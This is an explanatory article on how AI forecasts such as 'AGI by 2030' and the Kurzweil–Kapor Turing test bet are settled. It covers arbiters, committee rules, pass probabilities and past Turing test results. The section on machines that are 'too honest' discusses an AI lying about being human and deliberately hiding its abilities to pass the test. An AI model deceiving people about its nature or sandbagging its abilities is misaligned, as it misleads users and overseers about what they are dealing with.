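# Judges, panels and arbiters for AI milestone forecasts

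## Why some AI forecasts need someone to decide them

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern events that no instrument can detect. A common example is "Will there be artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030?", where AGI means roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Two people who agree on every fact about the AI systems of 2030 could still give opposite answers, even though the question has a date and a yes-or-no form and looks as easy to settle as one about an election.

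People already disagree in this way about today's systems. In September 2026, Musser talked to researchers on both sides for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI came with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because people could ask them for an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks that today's machines still fall short, since a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn. If the two had bet on "AGI by 2030", Agüera y Arcas could have claimed his winnings on the first day and Bach could have refused to pay, both in good faith.

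### Questions, bets and resolutions

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with probabilities. Its author writes resolution criteria, which are the conditions for deciding the answer, whether that is yes or no, a date or a number. Resolving the question means applying those criteria once the facts are known, and the result is called the resolution. In a bet, two sides agree that one will pay the other depending on the resolution.

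A prediction market lets many people trade such bets. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a contract pays $1 on a yes and nothing on a no. Someone who thinks a yes has a 60% chance expects to gain by buying at 45 cents, and such purchases push the price up, so people read a price of 45 cents as a probability of 45%. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without trading.

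A market's rules, not its title, govern how it is decided. As *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) points out, the answer depends on the sources the rules name, the end date, the edge cases and any later clarifications. The arbiter is the person or body that applies all this to what happened. On Kalshi, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member decides. On Polymarket, the owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA can vote on the outcome, and voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners. The arbiter matters a great deal because a wrong decision also sends the money to the wrong traders, as *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) stresses.

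Most prediction markets resolve without a dispute. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found disputes in 0.15% of markets that take their answer from a sports official and 1.01% of markets whose contracts had no identifiable source, a rate about seven times as high. The two groups also cover different subjects, so the gap does not prove that a missing source causes disputes. Still, a question about AGI is much more like the second group, because no official declares when AGI has been achieved.

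### Why "AGI" has no agreed meaning

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes a mix of supporters and detractors. Huang had already announced AGI in March, five months before Astra came out, according to Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026).

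AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. One of the many proposed tests, by the critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, would require a system to complete eight of ten very different tasks. High scores do not settle whether a system is AGI either. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% on the standard set-up. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, cautioned that even saturating it would not prove AGI.

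Forecasts about AGI are hard to decide partly because the level of ability is unclear. Under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?*, a trader complained that the question could refer to the average human, a person competent at the task, an expert or the best in the world. Ability is also separate from generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but, as Musser puts it, barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" for something both general and superhuman, though the researchers who adopted the term did not require it to be superhuman.

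People also disagree about which abilities count. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, that he had completed with the company's model Claude. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk took this as the arrival of superintelligence, AI well beyond the human level. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still could not learn to drive in twenty hours, as a teenager does. Their argument was about the word "superintelligence", but the same difficulty arises with other terms. More evidence will not settle a disagreement between someone who judges AI by its proofs and someone who judges it by how it learns to drive.

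### Turing's game and what he left open

Alan Turing faced this problem at the start of the field, when he took up the question "Can machines think?" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that answering it by looking at how people use the words would lead to an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In its first form, Turing's game has three players. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Later writers simplified the set-up to one machine and one human. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, calls that human the foil. In the version Shieber (2004) gives, the machine passes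 if, over many rounds, interrogators pick out the human no more often than they would by guessing.

Turing did not fix how long the interview should last or how skilled the interrogator should be. He did expect that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He wrote this as a forecast of how well machines would be doing by then, though people often treat it as the pass mark. A machine that just fulfilled the forecast would fail the test as Shieber describes it, because interrogators who are right 70% of the time are doing much better than chance. Shieber also leaves the length of the conversation "indeterminate".

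The interrogators' skill matters at least as much, and it changes over time. Shieber reports that Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that people easily unmask programs like Eliza, an early chatbot, which would have convinced them twenty-five years earlier. So a result depends on who asked the questions and when. Philosophers also dispute what a pass would show. Robert French thought the test was too hard because gaps in cultural knowledge that have little to do with intelligence could expose a machine, whereas John Searle and Ned Block thought an unthinking machine could in principle pass.

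Anyone who bets on "passing the Turing test" has to fill these gaps, as Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor did for their 2002 bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Such a bet involves two kinds of decision, which are easy to confuse because the word "judge" fits both. A test judge, Turing's interrogator, talks to the candidates and says which one is human. The arbiter of the bet decides whether the event as a whole meets the terms. Even if the machine fooled every test judge, the arbiter could still rule against it because the interviews lasted five minutes and the terms required two hours.

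### Ways to settle a vague target

The simplest approach is a fixed criterion, a condition meant to need no judgment, such as a score on a named benchmark. It works only if the criterion specifies everything needed to decide the outcome. Kalshi ran a market called "What will be the top AI model this month?" whose rule required a certain model to be "top-ranked" on a certain morning but did not specify the ranking. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded the market from its betting experiment on the grounds that the outcome depended on the operator's choice of leaderboard.

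For a concept as broad as AGI, question writers more often write an operational definition, a list of tests that stand in for the concept. Metaculus does this in its AGI questions. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* requires one system to meet every condition on a list, including expert-level work in at least five domains. Another condition is the ability to learn new tasks "with minimal instruction", and someone will have to decide how much instruction counts as minimal.

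Other forecasts depend on people to decide them. Manifold's *“Agents” and “AGI” will be outdated terms* resolves to whatever the Forbes columnist Rob Toews concludes when he reviews his own predictions for 2030. The market's creator says he is free to bet because he has no power over the outcome. With a panel, whose members vote or try to agree, the result depends less on one person's views or survival. A poll counts the opinions of a large group, which is close to what Turing refused to do. Polymarket's vote of coin owners resembles a poll, except that the voters have money at stake.

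A company's own announcement can also settle a forecast. The Kalshi contract in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* resolves yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, whether or not it has. (Solflare is a cryptocurrency wallet through which people trade such contracts.) The contract in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* accepts an announcement from any company but rules out phrases such as "AGI-like". Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* counts a credible announcement even if scientists later contradict it.

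A forecast about an announcement may need an arbiter to decide whether a statement counts as one. A Polymarket contract, reproduced by the data site Struct, resolves yes if OpenAI "or an official representative" announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A company's president would normally be an official representative, but "personally" suggests he was speaking for himself. *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, a contributor article in Entrepreneur, states that OpenAI itself never made the claim.

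The newest approach is to have a language model decide. On one Manifold market about AGI announcements and related events, an AI system searches the web, clarifies the criteria, and adds and resolves options.

Any of these arrangements can go wrong in two directions. A false yes is a yes resolution although the intended event did not happen, and a false no is a no resolution although it did. Astral Codex Ten describes a clear false yes on Polymarket. The question was whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and the rules relied on the maps of a respected research institute. Hours before the deadline the institute's map showed the town as captured, which was untrue. The market resolved yes, and the institute later disowned the change. A possible false no came after American forces raided Venezuela and seized its president. Polymarket had defined "invasion" as an offensive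 meant to establish control over territory, so the question resolved no, to the anger of traders who thought they had watched an invasion. For AGI the typical errors would look like this:

| Way to settle | How a false yes could arise | How a false no could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criterion | A narrow system reaches the score | Nobody runs the test before the deadline |
| List of tests | A system passes every test and fails at ordinary work | One outdated test on the list stays unpassed |
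| One named person | The person has a low bar or a stake in the result | The person's standard rises with each advance |
| Panel | Members follow the prevailing opinion | Members cannot agree in time |
| Poll | Voters go by headlines | Voters keep to an older, more demanding idea of AGI |
| Company announcement | A company uses the word to sell a product | A company has legal or commercial reasons to keep quiet |
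| Language model | Its search results contain a false report | It misses evidence or confuses dates |

### What a market price estimates

Prediction markets pay traders according to how a question resolves, so a price estimates the chance of a yes resolution, which can differ a good deal from the chance of the event. In the spring of 2026, the Kalshi contract on an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2030 stood at 44%, the one on an announcement by any company at 71%, and the Manifold question with the list of conditions at 50%. A newspaper could have reported each as "the chance of AGI by 2030". The exact gaps mean little because the prices come from different weeks and the Manifold market had few traders, but the three questions did not all concern the same event.

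Much of prediction markets' reputation comes from elections. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, cites a study in which the Iowa Electronic Markets beat the polls in 451 of 596 comparisons made more than a hundred days before the vote. Elections usually end with an official winner. When a contract's terms are open to argument, traders also have to forecast how the arbiter will rule, and they can get that wrong even when they know all the facts. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran. Traders agreed that an operation to rescue an aircrew did not count, so the price fell almost to zero, but the contract then resolved yes.

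A short formula separates the two things. Let p be the chance that the event happens, s the chance of a yes resolution if it does, and f the chance of a yes resolution if it does not. A yes can come about in either case, so

P(yes) = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The first term covers correct yes resolutions and the second covers false ones. The chance of a false no is (1 − s)·p.

In an invented example, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. One market depends on a strict test that perhaps nobody will run, so it has a 60% chance of resolving yes if AGI arrives and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Its price should be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.27. Another market has a lenient arbiter, which raises those chances to 90% and 15%, and its price should be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.45. The prices differ by 18 points even though traders in both markets hold the same view of AI.

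A yes would be right 89% of the time under the strict test (0.24 out of 0.27) and 80% of the time under the lenient arbiter. A no would be more reliable under the lenient arbiter, because AGI would have arrived in only 7% of that market's no resolutions, compared with 22% of the strict market's.

A reader who knows s and f can work back from the price to the event:

p = (P(yes) − f) / (s − f)

For the strict market this gives (0.27 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.4, and for the lenient one (0.45 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.4. The method assumes that the price is a fair estimate of the chance of a yes resolution, but fees, thin trading and years of waiting for a payout can distort the price. The method also becomes unreliable when s and f are close, because the arbiter is then about as likely to say yes without the event as with it.

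In practice nobody knows s and f for AGI, so readers have to guess them for their own definition of it, and the guesses greatly affect p. For example, the price on an announcement by OpenAI is 44%. If there is a 0.7 chance that the company would announce AGI once it existed, a reader who puts the chance of an unfounded announcement at 0.2 gets p = 0.48. A more cynical reader, who puts it at 0.4, gets p = 0.13.

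## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and its judging rules

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, co-founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. They meant it to be the first wager on Long Bets, a website where the non-profit Long Now Foundation keeps a public record of bets that run for years or decades.

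Few AI forecasts have terms as detailed as those of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. The rules specify who runs the test, who judges it, how long the interviews last and how the votes count, but not how to combine the results of several rounds, and that omission could determine who wins.

### What each man argued

*Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002) describes the test as one of impersonation. Kapor granted that a machine might one day get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win the quiz show Jeopardy, since both depend on recalling facts. But he argued that a free conversation can turn to anything in human life, and that people draw on bodies, senses and emotions that a computer lacks. Kurzweil expected machines to acquire knowledge by reading, but Kapor replied that people never write down most of what they learn through this kind of experience. He thought a smart judge who was determined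 to expose the machine would find the gap. He also pointed to the field's failed promises, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, which were supposed to match human specialists but worked only in narrow areas.

Kurzweil thought that written language can carry the whole range of human thought, so a competent test judge can probe all of it by typing. He believed no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test without human-level intelligence. He based his 2029 forecast on expected progress in both hardware and software. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection to get 20 million billion operations per second, and he expected ordinary chips to reach that speed before 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, eventually with blood-cell-sized scanners travelling through its capillaries.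 A machine built on the brain's principles could then educate itself by reading all of human literature. He agreed with Kapor that responding well to emotion is the hardest part, but he saw it as another brain function that a machine could copy.

AI has since developed in a way that fits neither essay very well. Large language models learned to converse from huge amounts of text, without brain scans. A pass by one of them would count heavily against Kapor's claim about unwritten knowledge, but it would not support Kurzweil's claim that engineers had to copy the brain first. The bet settles only whether a machine passes, so either man could win for reasons he did not give.

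### Who decides who won

Under the general rules of Long Bets, the bettors settle the bet themselves if both are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise the Long Now Foundation adjudicates. Bettors pay their stakes at the start as a donation, which the foundation invests. Half of the growth goes to the foundation and half to the eventual winnings. The foundation's share does not depend on which side wins, whereas a Polymarket voter who has also traded on the question can gain or lose money depending on the result.

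Long Bets always sets even odds and allows no partial wins, on the theory that this forces people to write clear terms. Even odds also limit what a bet reveals about the bettors' beliefs. Someone who accepts them presumably thinks his side is more likely than not to win, but he could be 55% or 99% sure. Because the winnings go to charity, he might even accept a bet he expected to lose, for the publicity.

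Under these general rules, the bet has its own, which Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) states that Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test before the end of 2029, and that Kapor wins otherwise. This clarifies the prediction's wording, since "by 2029" could also mean before the year begins. A three-member Turing Test Committee writes the detailed procedures and appoints the test judges. If the bettors disagree about what the judges' votes mean, neither the committee nor the judges can declare a winner, and the foundation makes the final decision.

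### The committee and its sessions

Kurzweil and Kapor, or their designees, each take one seat on the committee, and these two members choose a third. If they cannot agree, the foundation picks someone it considers qualified to represent a "middle ground" position. Commercial arbitration often works similarly, with each side naming one arbitrator and a third serving as chair.

If a bettor is unavailable, the foundation also fills his seat, and it must try to find the person who best represents the views he expressed in his essay for the bet. Both men are now in their seventies, so this provision may well be needed. If both were unavailable and their stand-ins could not agree on another member, the foundation would appoint the entire committee.

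The committee members, test judges and foils must all be "Human" as the rules define the term. A Human is a biological person, as understood in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence. The definition excludes people with genetic enhancements or neural implants, and it gives the use of an external computer as another example of enhancement. In 2002 this was a sensible way to keep out people with machine-enhanced minds. Read literally today, it might disqualify anyone who thinks better with the help of a chatbot, which by 2029 could include most of the people qualified to serve. The committee would presumably take it to mean that nobody may have such help during the test. A computer may be any non-biological system, including one that emulates neurons, but it may not contain living neurons.

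Kurzweil, his designee, another committee member or the foundation may call a test, known as a session, at any time. Whoever calls it selects or provides the one computer that takes part. A committee member who calls a session before the final one in 2029 must also find the money for it. The foundation need not run more than two of these early sessions if it judges that more would be too burdensome.

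This arrangement favours Kurzweil in one respect, because a single pass wins him the bet, whereas a failure costs him only the price of the session. Kapor cannot win before the end of 2029, however many machines fail. However, Kapor's committee member could call two early sessions with weak machines and so use up the number that the foundation has to run. The rules also do not specify who chooses the computer for the final session if several people want to. The committee's main duty is to prevent cheating, and it would probably stop such an obvious tactic, but it would have to rely on its own judgment to do so.

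### One trial, step by step

Each session consists of at least three trials, and each trial has three judges, three human foils and the computer. Every judge interviews all four candidates for two hours each by typed messages, as in the instant messaging of 2001. This adds up to 24 hours of interviews per trial and at least 72 per session. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. The foils and the computer should all respond as humanly as possible, and each may invent a life story.

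Each judge then marks every candidate as human or machine, and the computer passes the human-determination test if at least two of the three judges mark it as human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes the rank-order test if its median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two or more foils. It has to pass both tests.

The following ranks are an invented example:

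| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Foil 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Foil 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three judges might have marked this computer as human, since they don't have to call anyone a machine. It still fails, because its median rank of 2 matches or beats only Foil 3's. If Judge B swapped the ranks of the computer and Foil 1, the computer's ranks would become 2, 3 and 3, with a median of 3. It would then tie with Foil 2 and pass, because ties count in the computer's favour. One judge's slight preference between two candidates can therefore change the outcome of a trial.

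Even a perfect imitator would need some luck to pass the rank-order test. If a machine were so human that the judges could only rank the four candidates at random, its median rank would be 3 or 4 half the time. It always passes in those cases, because two foils could beat a median of 3 only with two 4s each, and the judges have just three 4s to give. With a median of 1, it always fails. With a median of 2, it passes only when one foil ranks 3 or 4 with every judge and the other two foils rank that high only once each. Such cases make up one sixteenth of all trials, so the machine's total chance of passing is 1/2 + 1/16, or about 56%. A machine that the judges found more human than the foils could do better.

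### What the rules leave open

The largest gap in the trial's rules is that they require no expertise of the test judges, whom the committee appoints "using its best judgment". Yet Kurzweil's claim that passing requires human-level intelligence depends on a competent judge, and Kapor pictured a smart one determined to expose the machine. The committee could choose three researchers who know the typical weaknesses of language models or three members of the public who have never tried to expose one, and either choice would satisfy the rules. The rules also don't require the human foils to be good at seeming human. The committee writes the judges' instructions too, so it decides whether they know that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine. If they know this and each must pick one as the machine, a judge who guesses at random will take the machine for a human three times out of four.

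Another gap in the rules is that they leave the committee to devise its own procedures for resolving deadlocks, and the members could deadlock over those too. Three people can settle any yes-or-no question by majority vote, but the rules do not prescribe one, and some of the choices have more than two options. If Kurzweil's member wanted amateur judges, Kapor's wanted AI researchers and the middle member wanted psychologists, no proposal would have a majority. The foundation could resolve such a stalemate through its general power to adjudicate.

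The rules also require at least three trials without explaining how many of them the computer must pass. The consequences are easiest to see for the human-determination test alone. Suppose that each judge, independently of the others, calls the machine human with chance q. The chance that exactly two judges do so is 3q²(1 − q), and the chance that all three do is q³. Adding the two gives the chance that the machine passes a trial:

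P(pass one trial) = 3q² − 2q³

At q = 0.3, the chance of passing one trial is 0.216. With three independent trials, the chance of passing all of them is 0.216³, or about 1%, and the chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.784³, or about 52%. The table gives the results for a weak, a middling and a strong machine.

| Chance that a judge calls the machine human (q) | Passes one trial | Must pass all three trials | Must pass two of three | One pass is enough |
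|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 1% | 12% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 48% | 88% | 99% |

A weak machine has a better chance if one pass is enough (52%) than a strong machine has if it must pass all three trials (48%). Kurzweil's member of the committee has an obvious reason to argue for the first rule, and Kapor's for the second, so the third member may affect the outcome as much as any advance in AI between now and 2029. The committee can also schedule more than three trials. With five, the weak machine's chance rises to 70% if one pass is enough and falls to 7% if it needs a majority.

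Extra sessions add to the uncertainty. If the weak machine needed to succeed in two trials out of three, it would have a 12% chance of success in one session, but about a 32% chance of succeeding in at least one of the two early sessions or the final.

All these figures assume that the judgments are independent, which is doubtful. If the same three people judge every trial, they may learn the machine's habits and catch it more easily. They may also all miss the same flaws. In the extreme case, where the machine fools either every judge in every trial or none, its chance of passing at q = 0.3 would be 30% under any rule for combining the trials. Real judges would fall between this extreme and full independence. The choice of combining rule matters most when the judges' errors are unrelated.

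Adding the rank-order test makes the strict reading even stricter. The perfect imitator, with a 56% chance of passing that test in each trial, would pass it in all three trials only 18% of the time, in at least two 59% of the time and in at least one 92% of the time. Its chance of passing both tests in the required number of trials can be no higher. If the committee required a machine to pass both tests in all three trials, one that nobody could tell from a person would lose more than four times out of five. The bettors can hardly have intended that, which is a good argument against the strictest reading, though nothing in the text excludes it.

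### Machines that are too honest or too clever

A machine might also fail the test for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. A reader of Astral Codex Ten commented that an overly honest AGI would fail at once by admitting that it is a computer. The reader concluded that passing the test may be sufficient for intelligence but is not necessary, as Turing had accepted in 1950.

In his argument for the bet, Kurzweil noted that the machine will have to invent a human history, whereas the human foils can use their own, and that most people could not sustain such a fiction convincingly. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, also writes that a program will have to appear much less intelligent than it is in many areas, since one that solved any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. Turing had expected his machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic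 for the same reason.

The AI's need to lie about being human makes a session harder to arrange and to pass, but not impossible. Some traders think this problem will decide the bet. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as well as the test demands, which "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. That seems too strong. A company may have good reasons not to release a model that denies being an AI, but the bet does not require a released product. Whoever calls the session provides the computer and could adapt a freely available model. Special training may not be necessary, since OpenAI's GPT-4.5 successfully impersonated people in five-minute tests when its prompt told it to. Sustaining an invented life story for two hours would be harder, though, and a developer's safety training might lead the model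 to admit that it is an AI if a judge sincerely asked for the truth.

If the bet is about human-level intelligence, as Kurzweil's argument suggests, then failing a brilliant machine because it won't lie would be a false no. But Kapor's essay is about whether a machine can pass for a human being, and on that reading the no would be correct. The same Manifold trader sides with Kapor. When another person suggested that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet by claiming victory over a machine that was merely not "dumb enough", the trader answered that the difficulty of precise imitation was Kapor's point all along.

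### Changing the rules or conceding

Kurzweil could try to solve the honesty problem by changing the rules. They allow a change on any of four grounds:

- the rules are inconsistent with each other;
- they are inconsistent with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine;
- they are unfair;
- they are infeasible to carry out.

The appeal to Turing's intent gives the most room to amend the rules. Kurzweil could argue that a test that fails an obviously intelligent machine for being honest no longer measures what Turing wanted it to. The lack of a rule for combining trials might also justify an amendment, perhaps on grounds of fairness.

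While both men are available, any change to the rules needs the agreement of both, so Kapor can refuse. If either becomes unavailable, the power to change the rules passes to the committee. Assuming the committee decides by majority, the middle member could then join Kurzweil's member to relax the terms, or Kapor's member to tighten them, over the remaining member's objection. A bettor's death or illness would thus remove his side's veto, even though the foundation would appoint someone to speak for his views.

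Kapor or Kurzweil could also concede. The general rules of Long Bets require only that both bettors be alive and agree, so they could end the bet without any interviews. Kapor might decide that AI has become capable enough to pass the test even if nobody has built a machine to take it, or Kurzweil might accept that nobody is going to build one. One trader on Manifold thinks a concession is the most likely way for the bet to end and expects it would cause chaos on the prediction markets.

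If Kapor conceded the bet, the wording of some prediction markets could make them hard to resolve. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil won. A concession could lead to such an announcement, but a later clarification on the market assumes that the foundation will decide based on a test it has arranged. A market on whether an AI will pass the Long Bets version of the test would be harder to resolve, because the test might never be held after a concession.

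In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, published a transcript of his conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims to follow. It was in his interest to accept the result, so his refusal is some evidence that he would hold a machine to the agreed standard.

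### What forecasters expect

Kurzweil has kept to his prediction of 2029. In June 2024 he told the radio programme Science Friday that he saw no reason to change it, though a pass would probably come sooner (*‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024). In May 2026 La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he still gave 2029 and thought it might be conservative. These statements concern the Turing test in general. His 2024 book describes the rules of the bet as "much more difficult" than other versions of the test, so he could be right about the test as most people understand it and still lose to Kapor.

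Forecasters disagree widely about the bet's outcome. On Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 525 forecasters put the chance of a yes at 85% at the end of October 2025. On 4 November, the corresponding Manifold market stood at 52%, according to the related questions listed under Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. A second Manifold market, with the same wording as the Metaculus question, stood at 55%, so the wording explains little of the gap.

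The price on Manifold has not moved much since. It was 58% in April 2025 and fell to 52% in November, and Accrue's *Manifold Creator* shows it at 54% in June 2026, with 985 traders. AI systems improved a great deal during those fourteen months, so the price would probably have risen if traders had mainly doubted whether machines would be able to pass. Its stability suggests that many of them are unsure about something else, such as whether anyone will provide a suitable machine or how strict the committee will be. This evidence is weak because the market uses play money and its traders may have foreseen the progress.

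Similar doubts could explain the gap between the two platforms. Suppose that both crowds see a 90% chance that a machine capable of human-level conversation will exist before 2030, and that both ignore the possibility of a false yes. The Metaculus figure then implies a 94% chance that such a machine would lead to a yes resolution (0.85 / 0.9), and the Manifold figure implies 58% (0.52 / 0.9). In this example, the crowds disagree only about the committee, the judges and whether developers would take part, but in reality they may also disagree about AI.

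The Metaculus forecasts are also hard to reconcile with one another. Another question (Metaculus, 2022) asks when an AI will first pass a long adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges and foils all try to expose the machine for two hours or more. In October 2025 the median answer was 10 May 2029, which implies a chance only slightly above half of a pass before 2030, compared with 85% for the bet. Only 175 people had answered that question, and they may be a more sceptical group. The difference would also make sense if forecasters expected the committee to appoint ordinary people as judges, because the bet's rules, unlike those of the long adversarial test, do not require experts.

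## How judges have performed in Turing tests that were run

The Kurzweil–Kapor rules let the committee appoint almost anyone as a test judge and write the judges' instructions. Past Turing tests give some idea of how much these choices matter. In one recent experiment, judges identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. In another, they picked the machine as the human in nearly three out of four games. The experiments used different machines, but they also differed in the time allowed, the judges and how the experimenters instructed the machine.

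### The first Loebner contest

The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest founded by Hugh Loebner. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held at the Computer Museum in Boston in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers found ten judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than typing ability, and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. They recruited the human foils the same way.

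The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass an unrestricted test, so it made the test easier. Each candidate talked about a single topic, such as Burgundy wines or Shakespeare, and the judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The second rule barred some of the best ways to expose a program. After the contest, Shieber asked the winning programmer, Joseph Weintraub, how he would have unmasked his own entry. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, both of which the rules forbade.

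Equipment failures left only two of the four human foils, and the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines. Each judge ranked the eight candidates from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The average ranks decided the prize, and both foils ranked above all six programs on average. But five of the ten judges placed Weintraub's program on the human side of the line. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so judges could interpret its nonsensical replies as whimsy. Across all six programs, the judges mistook a program for a human in eight of sixty verdicts.

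Some judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, a human who discussed Shakespeare, for a computer. Shieber reports that three judges did so, though the contest's organiser, Robert Epstein, counted two. At least one of them thought that no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

The instructions may have caused some of the errors. The judges knew that at least two candidates were human. Only two human foils were left, so a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to count a program as human to reach two. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that two judges had ignored the instructions.

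The contest continued until 2019, with conversations of 5 to 25 minutes. No program ever won the silver medal, which required fooling half of the judges in a test with a machine and a human side by side (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025, *A Rigorous Turing Test*).

### Why Eugene Goostman did not settle the bet

The 2014 contest that Eugene Goostman supposedly passed had a lower threshold. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading announced the pass. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the announcement treated Turing's 70% forecast as a pass mark, so a program had to fool only 30% of the judges. Weintraub's program would have met the same threshold in 1991, when it fooled half of its judges, although a restricted topic made its task easier.

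Warwick stressed that the 2014 conversations were unrestricted because nobody had set the topics in advance. Kurzweil thought that presenting the chatbot as a 13-year-old whose first language was not English was in effect a restriction. He also thought a program was quite likely to fool naive judges in five minutes. When he tried the program himself, it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. Asked how many marbles two and two make, it replied "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the number. A judge might accept that answer from a boy joking around in a foreign language.

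Kapor agreed with Kurzweil. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the test had been rigorous enough to settle their bet, and Kapor answered, "Not at all".

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Large language models converse much better than Eugene Goostman, and the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that some of them pass. The final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer test.

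The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as a judge and four as a foil. The judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a machine and a foil at the same time. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which of the two was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

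Every language model received a prompt describing the Turing test and asking it to convince the judge that it was human. Some also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o without the persona. The table shows how often the judges picked each machine as the human.

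| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

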